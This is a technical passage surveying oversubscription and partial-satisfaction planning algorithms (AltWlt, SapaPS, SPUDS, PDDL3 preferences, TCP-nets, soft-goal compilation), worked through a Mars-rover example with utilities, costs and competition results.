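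This approach can miss goals that are worthwhile only together. If the utility of Sample1 is lowered from 8 to 6, Sample1 and Image1 each have a net benefit of −1 alone, because either one requires the whole drive, and the other two goals have even lower net benefits. A planner that adds goals only while total net benefit rises therefore selects none, and the rover stays where it is. Yet Sample1 and Image1 together have a utility of 10 and a cost of 8. AltWlt, a successor to AltAltPS, reduces this problem by building a separate set around each goal, even one that is not worthwhile alone, and keeping the best set.

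### SapaPS and anytime search

SapaPS never commits to a set of goals. *Scaling Up Metric Temporal Planning* (Do, 2004) presents it as an extension of Sapa, a planner for actions that take time and consume resources. Benton and colleagues describe the search in full.

The design relies on the fact that, when all goals are soft, every path in the search tree is an acceptable plan, so paths differ only in quality. For a state s reached from the initial state I by plan π, the benefit so far is

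g(s) = u(s) − u(I) − c(π).

The heuristic h(s) estimates the most benefit that any continuation from s could add. Stopping is always an option, so the true value, h*(s), is never negative. The sum f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the net benefit of the best plan that passes through s, excluding any utility the initial state already had. The planner keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet expanded, and a record of the best plan so far, initially the empty plan. It repeats the following steps.

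1. Take the open state with the highest f. If its h is zero, stop.
2. Otherwise, generate every state that one action can reach from it.
3. If a new state has a higher g than the best plan so far, record the plan that leads there, and discard all open states whose f does not exceed the new record.
4. Add each new state to the list if its f exceeds the record.

If some goals are hard, the planner records a plan only when its final state satisfies all of them.

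Suppose that h is exact and the rover has its original utilities. Driving to location 1 gives g = −4, because the rover has used 4 units of energy and achieved no goals. Sample1 and Image1 are together worth 12 and need 4 more units of energy, so h = 8 and f = 4. Driving first to location 2 gives f = 3, and driving first to location 3 gives f = 1. The planner therefore expands the state at location 1. Taking the sample raises g to 1, which is better than the empty plan, so the planner records this new plan. Taking the image then raises g to 4. No open state has an f above 4, so the planner discards them all and the search ends with the best plan.

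An algorithm of this kind is "anytime", meaning that a user can interrupt it at any point and receive the best plan found so far. This is most useful when many goals can be achieved at low cost, because the planner then tends to find a series of improving plans. When there are only a few goals and they are hard to reach or barely worth their cost, it may find few plans between the empty plan and the best one.

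Given enough time and memory, the search finds the best plan if h is admissible, which here means that h(s) is never below h*(s). Benton and colleagues prove that the search must end, because every action has a positive cost and total utility is finite, so any sufficiently long plan has negative net benefit. They also prove that the search cannot lose the best plan, because it discards a state only when even an optimistic estimate fails to beat the best plan found so far. If h were too low, the search could prune the best plan or end early at a state where h is zero although more benefit remains.

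### Pruning relaxed plans

SapaPS estimates h in the opposite way to AltAltPS. It starts with a relaxed plan that achieves every goal, then removes the goals that cost more to achieve than they are worth. Actions delete nothing in the relaxed problem, so the rover at location 0 can make all three drives from there.

| Action in the relaxed plan | Cost | Goals it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Drive 0–1 | 4 | Sample1, Image1 |
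| Drive 0–2 | 4 | Image2 |
| Drive 0–3 | 6 | Sample3 |
| Take Sample1 | 3 | Sample1 |
| Take Image1 | 1 | Image1 |
| Take Image2 | 1 | Image2 |
| Take Sample3 | 3 | Sample3 |

The planner works backwards from the goals to find which of them each action supports. It then compares each goal's utility with the cost of the actions that support only that goal. The two actions that support only Image2 cost 5, more than its utility of 2, and the two that support only Sample3 cost 9, more than its utility of 7. The planner removes both goals and those actions. Sample1 and Image1 share a drive, so the actions that support only one of them cost 3 and 1, well below the goals' utilities of 8 and 4. The remaining relaxed plan has a utility of 12 and a cost of 8, which gives h = 4, the best net benefit available.

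Pruning handles the case in which greedy construction failed. If Sample1 is worth 6, it still exceeds the 3 units that it alone requires, so the planner keeps it along with Image1 and estimates a net benefit of 2. But considering goals one at a time can leave too many in the plan. If Sample1 were worth 4 and Image1 worth 2, each would be worth at least as much as its own experiment costs, yet together they would bring 6 for a cost of 8. SapaPS therefore also considers removing goals in pairs, but not in larger groups, because checking every subset would take too long. On the competition problems that Benton and colleagues tried, checking pairs changed the quality of the plan in only two cases, once for the better and once for the worse.

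The estimate is not admissible. Suppose that Image2 is worth 4 instead of 2. The relaxed plan still uses 5 units to collect it, because it drives there from location 0, so the planner removes it and again estimates 4. A real rover could continue from location 1 and collect Image2 with 3 more units, for a total net benefit of 5. The lowest-cost relaxed plan would have used the shorter road, but finding it is NP-hard, so SapaPS uses a good relaxed plan that it can compute quickly. The limit on the size of the subsets it removes is a second source of error.

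SapaPS reduces the damage in two ways. It doubles h when deciding whether to discard a state, so an estimate that is somewhat too low does not rule the state out. It also continues searching after it reaches a state with h = 0, until it hits a limit on time or on the number of states. Because the planner recomputes the estimate at every state, it can also correct some early mistakes. For example, once the rover has taken Sample1 and Image1 at location 1, the new relaxed plan goes from there to location 2, counts a cost of 3 for Image2, and keeps the goal. These measures do not restore the guarantee of optimality.

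### When the chosen goals conflict

Selecting goals in advance lets any planner that handles ordinary goals and action costs do the planning, but the chosen goals may not all be achievable together. Benton and colleagues give the example of three blocks and three soft goals: A on B, B on C, and C on A. Any two are compatible, but all three would make a circle. The three goals are a minimal unsolvable subset, and a planner that checks goals only in pairs would not detect the conflict.

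AltWlt checks pairs of goals by adding a penalty to a goal's cost when the actions in the goal's relaxed plan would interfere with those of a goal already chosen. To test whether this was enough, Benton and colleagues compared AltWlt with YochanPS, an adaptation of SapaPS that they had entered in the 2006 International Planning Competition, on five domains from that competition. In four of them (storage, trucks, chemical pathways and a travelling purchaser), AltWlt selected goals and then reported that no plan could achieve them.

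A simplified storage problem shows how this happens. A hoist moves a crate between two depots. The goals include having the crate in depot 0, having the hoist in depot 0, and having them in different depots. Here too, any two of these goals are compatible, but all three together are not. The third goal holds at the start because the crate is still in its container and so in neither depot. AltWlt therefore needs no actions to achieve it, finds nothing for the other goals to interfere with, and adds no penalty. It selects all three goals and two others, and the planner fails.

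The result was very different in the fifth domain, a version of the rover problem in which goals rarely conflicted. AltWlt solved 16 of the 20 problems and YochanPS solved all 20, but AltWlt found the better plan in 12 of those 16 and was usually faster. On one problem, AltWlt reached its final plan in 0.324 seconds, while YochanPS took 172.53 seconds. So choosing goals before the search can be the better strategy when goals interact mainly through shared costs. It becomes unreliable when goals conflict, because detecting every conflict can be as hard as solving the planning problem.

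Choosing goals during the search did not make large problems easy either. In the competition, YochanPS solved 13 of the 20 trucks problems, while two rival planners solved 3 and 4, and SGPlan, the overall winner, solved all 20. On the storage problems, YochanPS solved 5 and SGPlan solved 20. Part of the difficulty was that YochanPS wrote out every possible instance of every action before the search began, and one pathways problem would have required well over a million. YochanPS still did better than a version of itself that first converted the soft goals into ordinary ones.

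Early selection can also turn the principal's soft goals into hard ones. AltAltPS and AltWlt return failure if any selected goal is out of reach, as if a plan that achieved all the others were no better than no plan. Smith's planner avoids this by taking the goals one at a time, so an unachievable goal need not prevent it from achieving the others. SapaPS avoids it too, because it can always return the best plan it has found so far.

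### Goals selected again under a cost bound

Selecting goals in advance remained attractive for problems with a fixed budget. García-Olaya, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2011), in *Using the Relaxed Plan Heuristic to Select Goals in Oversubscription Planning Problems*, took up Smith's version of the task. They objected that Smith's basis set depended on a threshold set by hand for each domain. Their method replaces the map of cities with a table of distances between goals. The distance from goal x to goal y is the estimated cost of achieving y from the state where a plan for x alone would end. The rover's distances are as follows.

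| From | To Sample1 | To Image1 | To Image2 | To Sample3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Sample1 | – | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Image1 | 3 | – | 3 | 8 |
| Image2 | 5 | 3 | – | 7 |
| Sample3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | – |

The planner runs a beam search over sets of goals, adding the distances as it goes. Taking Sample1, Image1 and Image2 in that order gives a total distance of 7 + 1 + 3 = 11, so the set fits within a bound of 12. The planner selects the set with the highest total utility among those that fit.

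These distances are exact for the rover because each goal requires a single drive. In general they come from relaxed plans, since computing them exactly proved impractical. An optimal planner found the distances from the start in only 22 of 40 rover problems. For n goals the method needs n² relaxed plans, each for one goal, compared with roughly n³ in the worst case for the approach used in AltWlt. The drawback is that each distance reflects a plan for the preceding goal alone. If the rover warms its camera for Image1 and then takes Sample1, the distance from Sample1 to Image2 is still computed as if the camera were cold.

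García-Olaya and colleagues tested the method on 152 problems from six domains, each with two sets of utilities, one equal for all goals and the other drawn at random between 1 and 10. They found a plan for all the goals, then set the bound at 25, 50 or 75 percent of its cost. For each problem and set of utilities, a planner's score was the utility it achieved divided by the highest utility any planner achieved, so the maximum total for each bound was 304.

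| Method | Bound 25% | Bound 50% | Bound 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals selected by distance | 223 | 251 | 269 |
| Soft goals converted to ordinary goals | 235 | 251 | 251 |
| Mips-XXL | 174 | 157 | 139 |
| Greedy selection by utility | 149 | 199 | 228 |

The distance method was ahead under the loosest bound but behind under the tightest. A tight bound prunes the search so heavily that a planner that keeps refining its plans can explore much of what remains. Selection had a clearer advantage in speed. Under the loosest bound, the distance method took 4,978 seconds in total to find its plans, while the conversion method took 22,118 seconds to find its best ones. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the conversion method and Mips-XXL were built for net benefit and their heuristics largely ignored the cost bound. The same researchers returned to the approach ten years later in *Selecting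 goals in oversubscription planning using relaxed plans* (2021).

Unlike AltWlt, the 2011 planner has a fallback when it finds no plan for the selected goals in the time allowed. It keeps dropping the goal with the lowest utility and trying again until it finds a plan or no goals remain. This is sensible when the goals need slightly too much energy, because it saves energy at little loss of utility. It works less well when the goals conflict. Suppose that the three goals of the circular tower are worth 5 each, and that a fourth goal, worth 1, has nothing to do with the blocks. The planner first drops the fourth goal, although it conflicts with nothing, and then drops one of the other three. The principal gets a utility of 10 when 11 was possible. The six test domains contained no mutually exclusive goals, so the experiments could not show how often this would happen.

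## Penalties, rankings and goals whose values depend on one another, 2005 to 2011

The planners that Smith, the Arizona State group and García-Olaya's group built choose goals in different ways, but they all require the principal to supply one number per goal. From 2005, other researchers worked on letting principals state preferences about the course of a plan, values that depend on combinations of goals, and rankings without numbers.

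### Penalties for unmet preferences

The International Planning Competition compares planners on a shared set of problems, all written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Until 2005 that language had no way to mark a goal as optional. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added one for the 2006 competition, which they wanted to judge more by the quality of plans and less by speed. The principal labels a condition as a preference, gives it a name, and states in a metric how much it costs to violate it. With the utilities from the earlier table, the rover's goals look like this:

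```
(:goal (and
   (preference s1 (have sample1))
   (preference i1 (have image1))
   (preference i2 (have image2))
   (preference s3 (have sample3))))

(:metric minimize
   (+ (* 8 (is-violated s1)) (* 4 (is-violated i1))
      (* 2 (is-violated i2)) (* 7 (is-violated s3))))
```

The expression "is-violated" counts the preferences of a given name that the plan fails to satisfy, so each count here is 0 or 1. The empty plan scores 8 + 4 + 2 + 7 = 21, and each achieved goal subtracts its utility from that total, so minimising the penalties is the same as maximising additive utility. With 12 units in the battery, the best plan again achieves Sample1 and both images, with a penalty of 7 for missing Sample3. If the principal adds the energy used to the metric, the problem becomes net-benefit planning. Achieving Sample1 and Image1 then scores 9 in penalties plus 8 in energy, or 17, which is 21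 minus their net benefit of 4. A goal without the "preference" label is still a hard goal.

The violation count depends on where the principal puts the label, so the same words in a different order can produce a different count. Gerevini and Long use the example of a group of tourists who should all visit Paris. If one preference covers the whole group, the count is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. Once one tourist cannot go, the planner therefore gains nothing by sending the others. If each tourist has a separate preference under a shared label, the count is the number of tourists who miss Paris.

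A preference without a name automatically gets a weight of 1. If the geologists left all four of their goals unnamed, the planner would rank outcomes by how many goals they achieve. Any three goals would then rank above any two, which is a much stronger assumption than Wellman and Doyle were willing to make about a list of goals.

Weights can also commit the principal to trade-offs that nobody stated. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, a person with three jobs to finish would also like to finish reviewing a paper and take a coffee break, preferably when colleagues take theirs. Getting home at a reasonable time matters more to this person than finishing the review or having company on the break. Gerevini and Long represent these preferences with a penalty of 5 for every hour worked, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 for having no break at all and 1 for leaving the paper unfinished.

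| Plan | Hours | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs only | 4 | 20 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 27 |
| Jobs, review, break alone | 6 | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| Jobs, review, sociable break | 8 | 40 |

The shortest plan is best. The extras are worth 7 in total, so the metric allows at most 84 minutes for them, a limit that does not follow from the original wish. If the planner measured time in minutes with the same weights, the limit would be less than a minute and a half.

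PDDL3 does not distinguish degrees of satisfaction as Haddawy and Hanks did, but a principal can build them from several preferences. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) shows this in a competition problem about a buyer who sends trucks to markets to stock a depot. Each type of goods has three preferences, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8. An empty depot violates all three, for a total penalty of 30. Stock at level 1, 2 or 3 violates one, for a penalty of 12, 10 or 8 respectively, and stock at level 4 violates none. The first level of stock therefore reduces the penalty by 18, the second and third by 2 each, and the fourth by 8. These steps are adequate for a benchmark, but few buyers would deliberately choose them.

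### Preferences about the course of a plan

A soft goal concerns only the state in which the plan ends. PDDL3 also lets the principal state preferences about the trajectory, the sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ that the plan passes through. Three of its operators are:

- **always** φ: the condition φ holds in every state.
- **sometime** φ: φ holds in at least one state.
- **sometime-before** φ ψ: if φ holds in a state Sᵢ, then ψ held in some earlier state Sⱼ, with j < i.

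Other constraints cover deadlines and conditions that should become true at most once. Any of them can be either a hard constraint or a preference with a penalty for violating it.

Suppose the geologists would like the battery never to fall below 4 units. The plan for Sample1 and both images ends with 1 unit, while the plan for Sample1 and Image1 ends with exactly 4. Adding Image2 raises the utility by 2, so the rover leaves that image out if the penalty for falling below 4 units is more than 2. The penalty is the same whether the battery falls to 3 units or to zero, so once it has to fall below 4, the metric doesn't reward saving the remaining charge.

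The geologists might also want a close-up of the rock at location 1 before the drill disturbs it. They can write this as a sometime-before preference, with Sample1 as φ and Image1 as ψ. If the rover takes both, satisfying the preference affects only their order and uses no extra energy. But a plan that never takes Sample1 also satisfies the preference, which applies only if the sample is taken. If the camera fails and the penalty exceeds 8, the planner gives up the sample to avoid the penalty. Geologists who only want the two experiments in the right order would have to keep the penalty below the sample's value.

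Planners commonly track such a preference with an automaton, a small diagram of states in which the current position changes as the plan proceeds. Coles and Coles (2013), in *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces*, draw the one for sometime-before. It starts in a satisfied position. If the rover takes the image first, the preference stays satisfied whatever happens later. If it takes the sample first, the automaton moves to a position it can never leave, and the planner adds the penalty. HPlan-P, a planner that Jorge Baier and colleagues describe in the *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* (2006) of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, writes the automaton's position into the planning problem as extra facts. A preference about the whole trajectory then becomes a soft goal about the final state, and the planner can use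 relaxed plans to estimate how difficult it is to satisfy.

In the buyer's problem, most preferences about trajectories have low weights, from 1 to 3, because the organisers cared more about what the trucks brought back than about how. The two exceptions have a weight of 13 each and require that neither of two types of goods ever has a higher stock level than a third. If the markets can supply the third type only up to level 2, raising one of the others from level 2 to level 3 reduces the stock penalties by 2 but adds a penalty of 13, so the best plan leaves those goods at the market.

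### The 2006 competition and its successors

The competition included 978 problems in 36 variants of seven domains (Gerevini 2006, *5th International Planning Competition*). Planners had 30 minutes per problem. The organisers compared planners that did not guarantee optimal plans mainly by the number of problems solved and the quality of the plans, and secondarily by speed. Three categories contained preferences: "simple" ones about the final state, "qualitative" ones about trajectories, and "complex" ones that added time and numerical quantities. Despite its name, the qualitative category also scored plans by weighted sums of penalties.

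SGPlan took first place in all sixteen domains of these three categories and won the first prize for planners without an optimality guarantee. *Constraint partitioning for solving planning problems with trajectory constraints and goal preferences* (2007) describes its approach, which splits a problem into parts, solves them separately and then repairs the conflicts between them. The competition's website, IPC-5, lists three other awards for distinguished performance: MIPS-XXL for simple and complex preferences and for hard trajectory constraints, YochanPS for simple preferences, and HPlan-P for qualitative preferences.

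These rankings show which planner did better than the others, but not how good its plans were. Haslum (2007) pointed out in *Quality of Solutions to IPC5 Benchmark Problems* that optimal planners had not solved most of the problems, so nobody knew how far the winning plans fell short of the best possible ones.

Later competitions gradually dropped soft goals. The 2008 competition kept them and added action costs (Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, 2011). Green's *International Planning Competition 2011* lists no track for preferences. In 2014 the organisers opened two preference tracks, one of them for optimal planners. They cancelled both after receiving two planners for one track and none for the other, although the deterministic part of the competition attracted 67 planners (Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, *What you always wanted to know about the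 deterministic part*, 2018). Research on preferences continued without a regular contest, and Coles and Coles were still using the 2006 and 2008 problems in 2013.

### Goals worth more or less together

Additive utility gives the wrong ranking when achieving one goal changes what another is worth. *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) gives everyday examples: a left shoe is worthless without the right one, two cars are worth less than twice as much as one, and a hotel reservation in Hawaii is useful only to someone with a ticket there. Rovers have goals of this kind too. Estlin and Gaines, at JPL, had already argued in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals* (2002) that achieving related goals may raise a goal's utility in one problem and lower it in another.

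Do, Benton and colleagues (2007), in *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, adopted a model called generalized additive independence. The principal gives a number f(Gₖ) to each set of goals Gₖ that matters as a set. The utility of the achieved goals G′ is the sum of the numbers for all the sets they contain:

u(G′) = Σ f(Gₖ), over all sets Gₖ ⊆ G′.

If every set contains a single goal, this is ordinary additive utility. A positive number for a larger set means that its goals are worth more together than apart, and a negative number means that they partly duplicate each other.

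Suppose the rocks at locations 2 and 3 belong to the same layer, so that an image of one helps the geologists interpret a sample of the other. The geologists add a term of 6 for achieving both Image2 and Sample3. The pair is now worth 2 + 7 + 6 = 15 instead of 9. It needs 12 units of energy, so under a bound of 12 it replaces Sample1 and the two images, which are still worth 14, as the best choice.

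The geologists could get the same result at this bound by raising the value of Sample3 alone from 7 to 13, but that would misstate their preferences. With a bound of 9, the planner would then fetch only Sample3, for a supposed utility of 13. The geologists actually value Sample3 without its companion image at 7, and they could have had Sample1 and Image1, worth 12, for 8 units of energy.

A negative term works the same way. If Sample1 and Image1 together have a term of −3, the image adds only 1, instead of 4, to the value of the sample. If the term were below −4, the geologists would rather not have the image once they had the sample, and Image1 would no longer be a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense.

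PDDL3 can also express these dependencies, because a preference may contain any logical condition on the final state. The geologists can add a fifth preference, for having both Image2 and Sample3, with a penalty of 6 if it is violated. Sample1 with both images then has a total penalty of 7 + 6 = 13, and Image2 with Sample3 has a total of 8 + 4 = 12. The metric adds the penalties for violated preferences, so it is additive over goals only if each preference concerns a single goal.

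The model can represent any utilities if the principal supplies enough terms. The rover's four goals have 15 non-empty subsets, so 15 terms are always enough, but twenty goals could need more than a million. If the principal considers only single goals and pairs, twenty goals need at most 210. Haddawy and Hanks had avoided this growth by using one constant for all interactions, but a single constant cannot represent a case where one pair of goals reinforce each other and another pair overlap.

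### Searching with dependent values

A planner can handle positive terms relatively easily by treating each one as an extra soft goal that becomes true when all the goals in the set are true. Negative terms are harder, Benton explains, because heuristics based on relaxed plans search for the lowest-cost way to reach each rewarded set and do not check whether leaving a goal out would be better.

Do and colleagues therefore combined a relaxed plan with a small integer program. Their planner, SPUDS, extends the anytime search of SapaPS and computes its main heuristic in three steps.

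1. Extract a low-cost relaxed plan that achieves every reachable goal.
2. For each action in it, record all the goals to which the action contributes.
3. Choose the goals that maximise the sum of their terms f(Gₖ) minus the cost of the actions they need. Choosing a goal requires every action that contributes to it, and a term counts only if the planner chooses all the goals in its set.

With the bonus of 6 and the net-benefit objective, the rover's relaxed plan again makes all three drives from location 0 and needs 22 units. SapaPS would again remove Image2 and Sample3, because its pruning ignores the bonus. The integer program keeps them, because together they are worth 15 and need 14 units. It selects all four goals and estimates a net benefit of 27 − 22 = 5. The rover can actually achieve all four for 18 units by driving from one location to the next, which gives a net benefit of 9. The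 estimate is too low and therefore not admissible, but it directs the search to the right goals. An admissible version counts only the units for the most demanding goal in each set, which gives 27 − 9 = 18, twice the true value.

Benton reports tests on 80 problems from four domains, with a ten-minute limit per problem. SPUDS with the relaxed-plan heuristic found a strictly better plan than every rival on 22 problems, and on 45 its plan was the best or within 0.1 percent of the best. The rivals included SPUDS with weaker heuristics, SapaPS, and iPUD, which translates the entire problem into an integer program with a fixed number of steps. On larger problems, iPUD often failed to find a good plan, or its number of steps was too small to contain one. SapaPS did poorly where achieving a single goal cost more than it was worth but achieving several together did not. SPUDS took 3 to 200 times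 as long as SapaPS to evaluate each state, but its heuristic's better guidance more than made up for the slower search.

The experimenters randomly generated the action costs, utilities and dependencies within limits they set for each domain. For instance, they made some purchases more valuable together and some of the rover's data redundant. The results show that a planner can exploit dependencies it is given, but no principal had to state them in these experiments.

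A later heuristic corrects the relaxed plan, in which the rover leaves location 0 three times. It uses an integer program that ignores the order of actions but requires the rover to arrive at each location as often as it leaves, except where it starts and ends. For the rover with the bonus, this gives exactly 9. Without the bonus it gives 5, although the best net benefit is 4, because the program allows a loop between locations 1 and 2 that the rover never reaches from location 0. The program can then count Sample1 and both images while subtracting only 4 units for driving.

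Benton, van den Briel and Kambhampati (2007), in *Finding Admissible Bounds for Over-subscription Planning Problems*, used the program to bound how much better the best plan could be than a given plan. On 14 problems with dependent utilities and known optimal values, the bound was within 2 percent of the optimum in 13 cases and 11 percent off in the other. It was much looser on seven rover problems from the 2006 competition, at 19 to 43 percent below the lowest possible penalty. The researchers attribute such errors to disconnected loops.

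### Conditional preferences and relative importance

Gerevini and Long considered setting priorities qualitatively before they settled on numerical weights. Weights were convenient for a competition, which needs an unambiguous way to rank plans. Someone with a single problem to solve may not need a score for every plan, and may find it easier to say which outcomes are better than others.

In *Planning with goal preferences and constraints*, Brafman and Chernyavsky (2005) note that when a classical planner reports failure, the user can only give up or change the goal and try again. They propose that the user describe preferences over the possible final states in advance, so that the system can plan for the most desirable feasible state.

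Their formalism, the TCP-net, contains two types of statement, both of which assume all else is equal. A conditional preference specifies which value of a variable is better, given the values of certain other variables. This solves the problem of Wellman and Doyle's raincoat, because the principal can state that wearing one is better in the rain and worse otherwise. A statement of relative importance specifies which of two variables to favour when the principal cannot have the better value of both. For the rover, "Sample3 is more important than Sample1" means that having Sample3 without Sample1 is better than the reverse, provided that the images are the same.

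Such statements let a planner rank many subsets that it could not rank from a list of goals. From the goals alone, a planner can rank 65 of the 120 pairs of subsets. If the geologists also state the relative importance of every two goals, in the order Sample3, Sample1, Image1, Image2, the planner can rank 110 pairs by chaining the statements together.

One of the ten remaining pairs is Sample1, Image1 and Image2 versus Image2 and Sample3. The list of goals also left this choice open with 12 units of energy. The geologists have compared only single goals, so their statements still do not determine whether Sample3 outweighs Sample1 and Image1 together.

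Brafman and Chernyavsky's planner still returns an answer. It translates the problem into variables and constraints and makes the solver assign the variables in an order that follows the net. A solver that considers Sample3 first, and includes each goal if it can, ends with Image2 and Sample3. Nothing the geologists said ranks another feasible outcome above this one, but they might reject it if someone showed them the alternative.

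### Strict priority

If the geologists do mean that Sample3 outweighs any combination of the other goals, they can use strict priority. The planner then compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked goal that only one of them achieves. The outcome that achieves this goal is better, whichever lower-ranked goals the other achieves.

With the order Sample3, Sample1, Image1, Image2 and a bound of 12, the planner can consider one goal at a time, as greedy insertion did when Sample3 headed its list. It again selects Image2 and Sample3. Greedy insertion therefore finds the best outcome under strict priority if the scheduler can rearrange the route at each step. The planner only has to check once per goal whether a plan exists, instead of examining every subset of goals.

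Weights can reproduce the same ranking. If Sample3 has a weight of 8, Sample1 4, Image1 2 and Image2 1, then Image2 and Sample3 total 9, while Sample1 and both images total 7. This works because each weight is greater than the sum of all the weights below it (for example, 8 > 4 + 2 + 1). The sixteen subsets receive the totals 0 to 15, so no two tie. Because the weights double at each step, the top-ranked of fifty goals would need a weight of more than 500 trillion.

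The same technique can make a preference as binding as a hard goal. Juma and colleagues translate planning problems for a solver that maximises the total weight of satisfied conditions, and they give each hard condition more weight than all the soft ones combined.

Giving a goal strict priority over a resource is more difficult, because the weight must exceed the greatest possible consumption, and the principal may not know what that is. For a constraint C that should always matter more than the plan's duration T, Gerevini and Long suggest minimising

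is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/T).

If T is at least 1, the second part stays below 1 however long the plan takes, so every plan that satisfies C is better than every plan that violates it. Duration matters only when comparing plans that both satisfy C or both violate it.

### Rankings of whole plans

Other languages apply priorities to trajectories as well as to final states. Son and Pontelli (2005) describe one called PP, whose basic elements are desires about the course of a plan, such as visiting location 2 before location 3. A user can rank these desires in strict order of priority and combine several rankings into one.

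Combining rankings can leave outcomes incomparable. Suppose one geologist ranks Sample3 first and another ranks Sample1 first, and they combine their rankings with the operator that prefers one plan to another only if it is better on both. With 12 units of energy, the first geologist prefers a plan that achieves Image2 and Sample3, and the second prefers one that achieves Sample1 and both images, so the combined preference ranks neither plan above the other. If the second geologist's ranking were used only to break ties in the first's, the plan with Image2 and Sample3 would be preferred.

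Meghyn Bienvenu, Christian Fritz and Sheila McIlraith designed a language in which any two plans are comparable. The user lists alternatives from best to worst and labels each with a value on an ordered scale, such as "best", "good", "fair" and "poor". A plan receives the value of the highest-ranked alternative it satisfies. Their planner guides its search by evaluating each partial plan both optimistically and pessimistically, as Baier and colleagues explain in the ICAPS volume.

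In this language, a list of alternatives ranks a plan only by the best alternative it achieves. If the geologists label Sample3 "best", Sample1 "good", Image1 "fair" and Image2 "poor", a plan for Sample3 alone ties with a plan for Sample3 and Image2, so the rover could stop with 3 units of energy left and Image2 untaken. To make the image count, the geologists must state a separate preference for each goal and combine the four in order of priority.

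The table compares what the different kinds of statement settle for the rover, assuming that the geologists have no use for leftover energy.

| What the geologists state | Pairs ranked | Pairs tied | Pairs left open | Best under a bound of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 65 | 0 | 55 | Not settled |
| Goals and the relative importance of every two | 110 | 0 | 10 | Not settled |
| Strict priority, Sample3 first | 120 | 0 | 0 | Image2, Sample3 |
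| Equal weights | 93 | 27 | 0 | Sample1, Image1, Image2 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2 and 7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | Sample1, Image1, Image2 |
| The same weights and a bonus of 6 | 118 | 2 | 0 | Image2, Sample3 |

A tie differs from an open pair, although a planner that must return one plan can pick either outcome in both cases. Tied outcomes are equally good according to the principal's statements, so even a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. In an open pair, the principal has not said how the outcomes compare, so they may remain unranked after a slight improvement to one. Later planners with unknown weights treat such gaps as uncertainty about the principal's preferences.

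The statements also take different amounts of work to specify. A principal must answer about sixty questions of the form "which of these two matters more?" to put twenty goals in order. Those answers are enough for statements of relative importance. For strict priority, the principal must also confirm that each goal outweighs all the lower ones together, which few people mean when they rank a list. For additive utility, the principal must give twenty numbers on a common scale, plus as many as 190 more for dependencies between pairs. Conditional preferences require no numbers, but a goal whose desirability depends on three others may require a separate statement for each of their eight combinations.

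## Turning soft goals into ordinary goals, 2009 to 2025

SapaPS and SPUDS rely on search methods and heuristics built specially for soft goals. In 2009 Keyder and Geffner showed that net-benefit problems with additive utility can be solved without them. Their method is a compilation, a translation of one planning problem into another kind whose solutions correspond to those of the original. It turns every soft goal into a hard one, so any planner that can minimise action costs can solve the result. The principal supplies the same numbers as before, but the utility of achieving a goal becomes the cost of giving it up.

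### Collect or forgo

For each soft goal p, the compilation adds a dummy hard goal p′, which records that the planner has dealt with p. Two new actions can achieve p′:

- **collect(p)** requires p to be true and costs 0.
- **forgo(p)** requires p to be false and costs u(p).

The planner begins in "normal mode", where it can use only the original actions. Another new action, "end", has zero cost and permanently switches the problem to "end mode", where only the collect and forgo actions are available. Every plan for the compiled problem therefore consists of a plan for the original problem, then "end", then one collect or forgo action for each soft goal. The planner cannot use both actions for the same goal, because each deletes a fact that both require, and no action restores it.

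The switch matters when a goal can become false again. Suppose the geologists also want the rover to finish at location 1. Without the two modes, the rover could collect that goal while passing through location 1 and then drive on to location 3.

Let π′ be the compiled version of a plan π, and let U be the total utility of all the soft goals. The original actions keep their costs and only the forgo actions add to them, so

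c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p), over all soft goals p that π does not achieve,

c(π′) = c(π) + U − u(s_π),

c(π′) = U − [u(s_π) − c(π)].

The expression in brackets is the net benefit. Since U is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest compiled cost has the highest net benefit.

For the rover, with its original utilities, U is 21. The plan for Sample1 and Image1 uses 8 units of energy and incurs costs of 2 for forgoing Image2 and 7 for forgoing Sample3. Its compiled cost is 17, which is 21 minus the net benefit of 4. Achieving all four goals costs 18. The cost of forgoing a goal is the same whether the goal could not be achieved or was not worth the energy.

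These totals match the scores from the PDDL3 metric, but a PDDL3 planner has to work out the penalties from the final state. An earlier compilation by Stefan Edelkamp also removed soft goals, but it left a metric that depended on the final state. Keyder and Geffner point out that the heuristics of the time could not handle such metrics. Their compilation turns the penalties into action costs, which many planners could already handle.

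The compilation adds two actions for each soft goal, plus "end", without listing the subsets of goals. The rover's four soft goals therefore require nine new actions, and twenty goals would require 41. However, the planner could deal with four goals in 24 different orders, all with the same cost. Keyder and Geffner avoid this duplication by fixing an arbitrary order and making each dummy goal a precondition for dealing with the next. After "end", there are then five possible stages, from no goals dealt with to all four, instead of 16 possible sets of goals already dealt with. With twenty goals, there are 21 stages instead of more than a million sets.

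### Combinations of goals and conditions to avoid

A similar method works for utilities attached to logical formulas. Each formula gets a new fact, which the planner treats as a soft goal. After "end", the planner can add this fact at no cost if the formula holds. If the formula lists alternatives, each alternative has its own action for adding the fact. If it lists several requirements, each with its own alternatives, the planner marks each requirement as met once one of its alternatives holds, and then uses one more action to add the formula's fact.

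The compilation can handle goals that are worth more together. Adding the earlier bonus of 6 for achieving both Image2 and Sample3 raises U to 27. The plan for Sample1 and Image1 now has a compiled cost of 8 + 2 + 7 + 6 = 23, while the plan for all four goals still costs 18, so the planner chooses all four.

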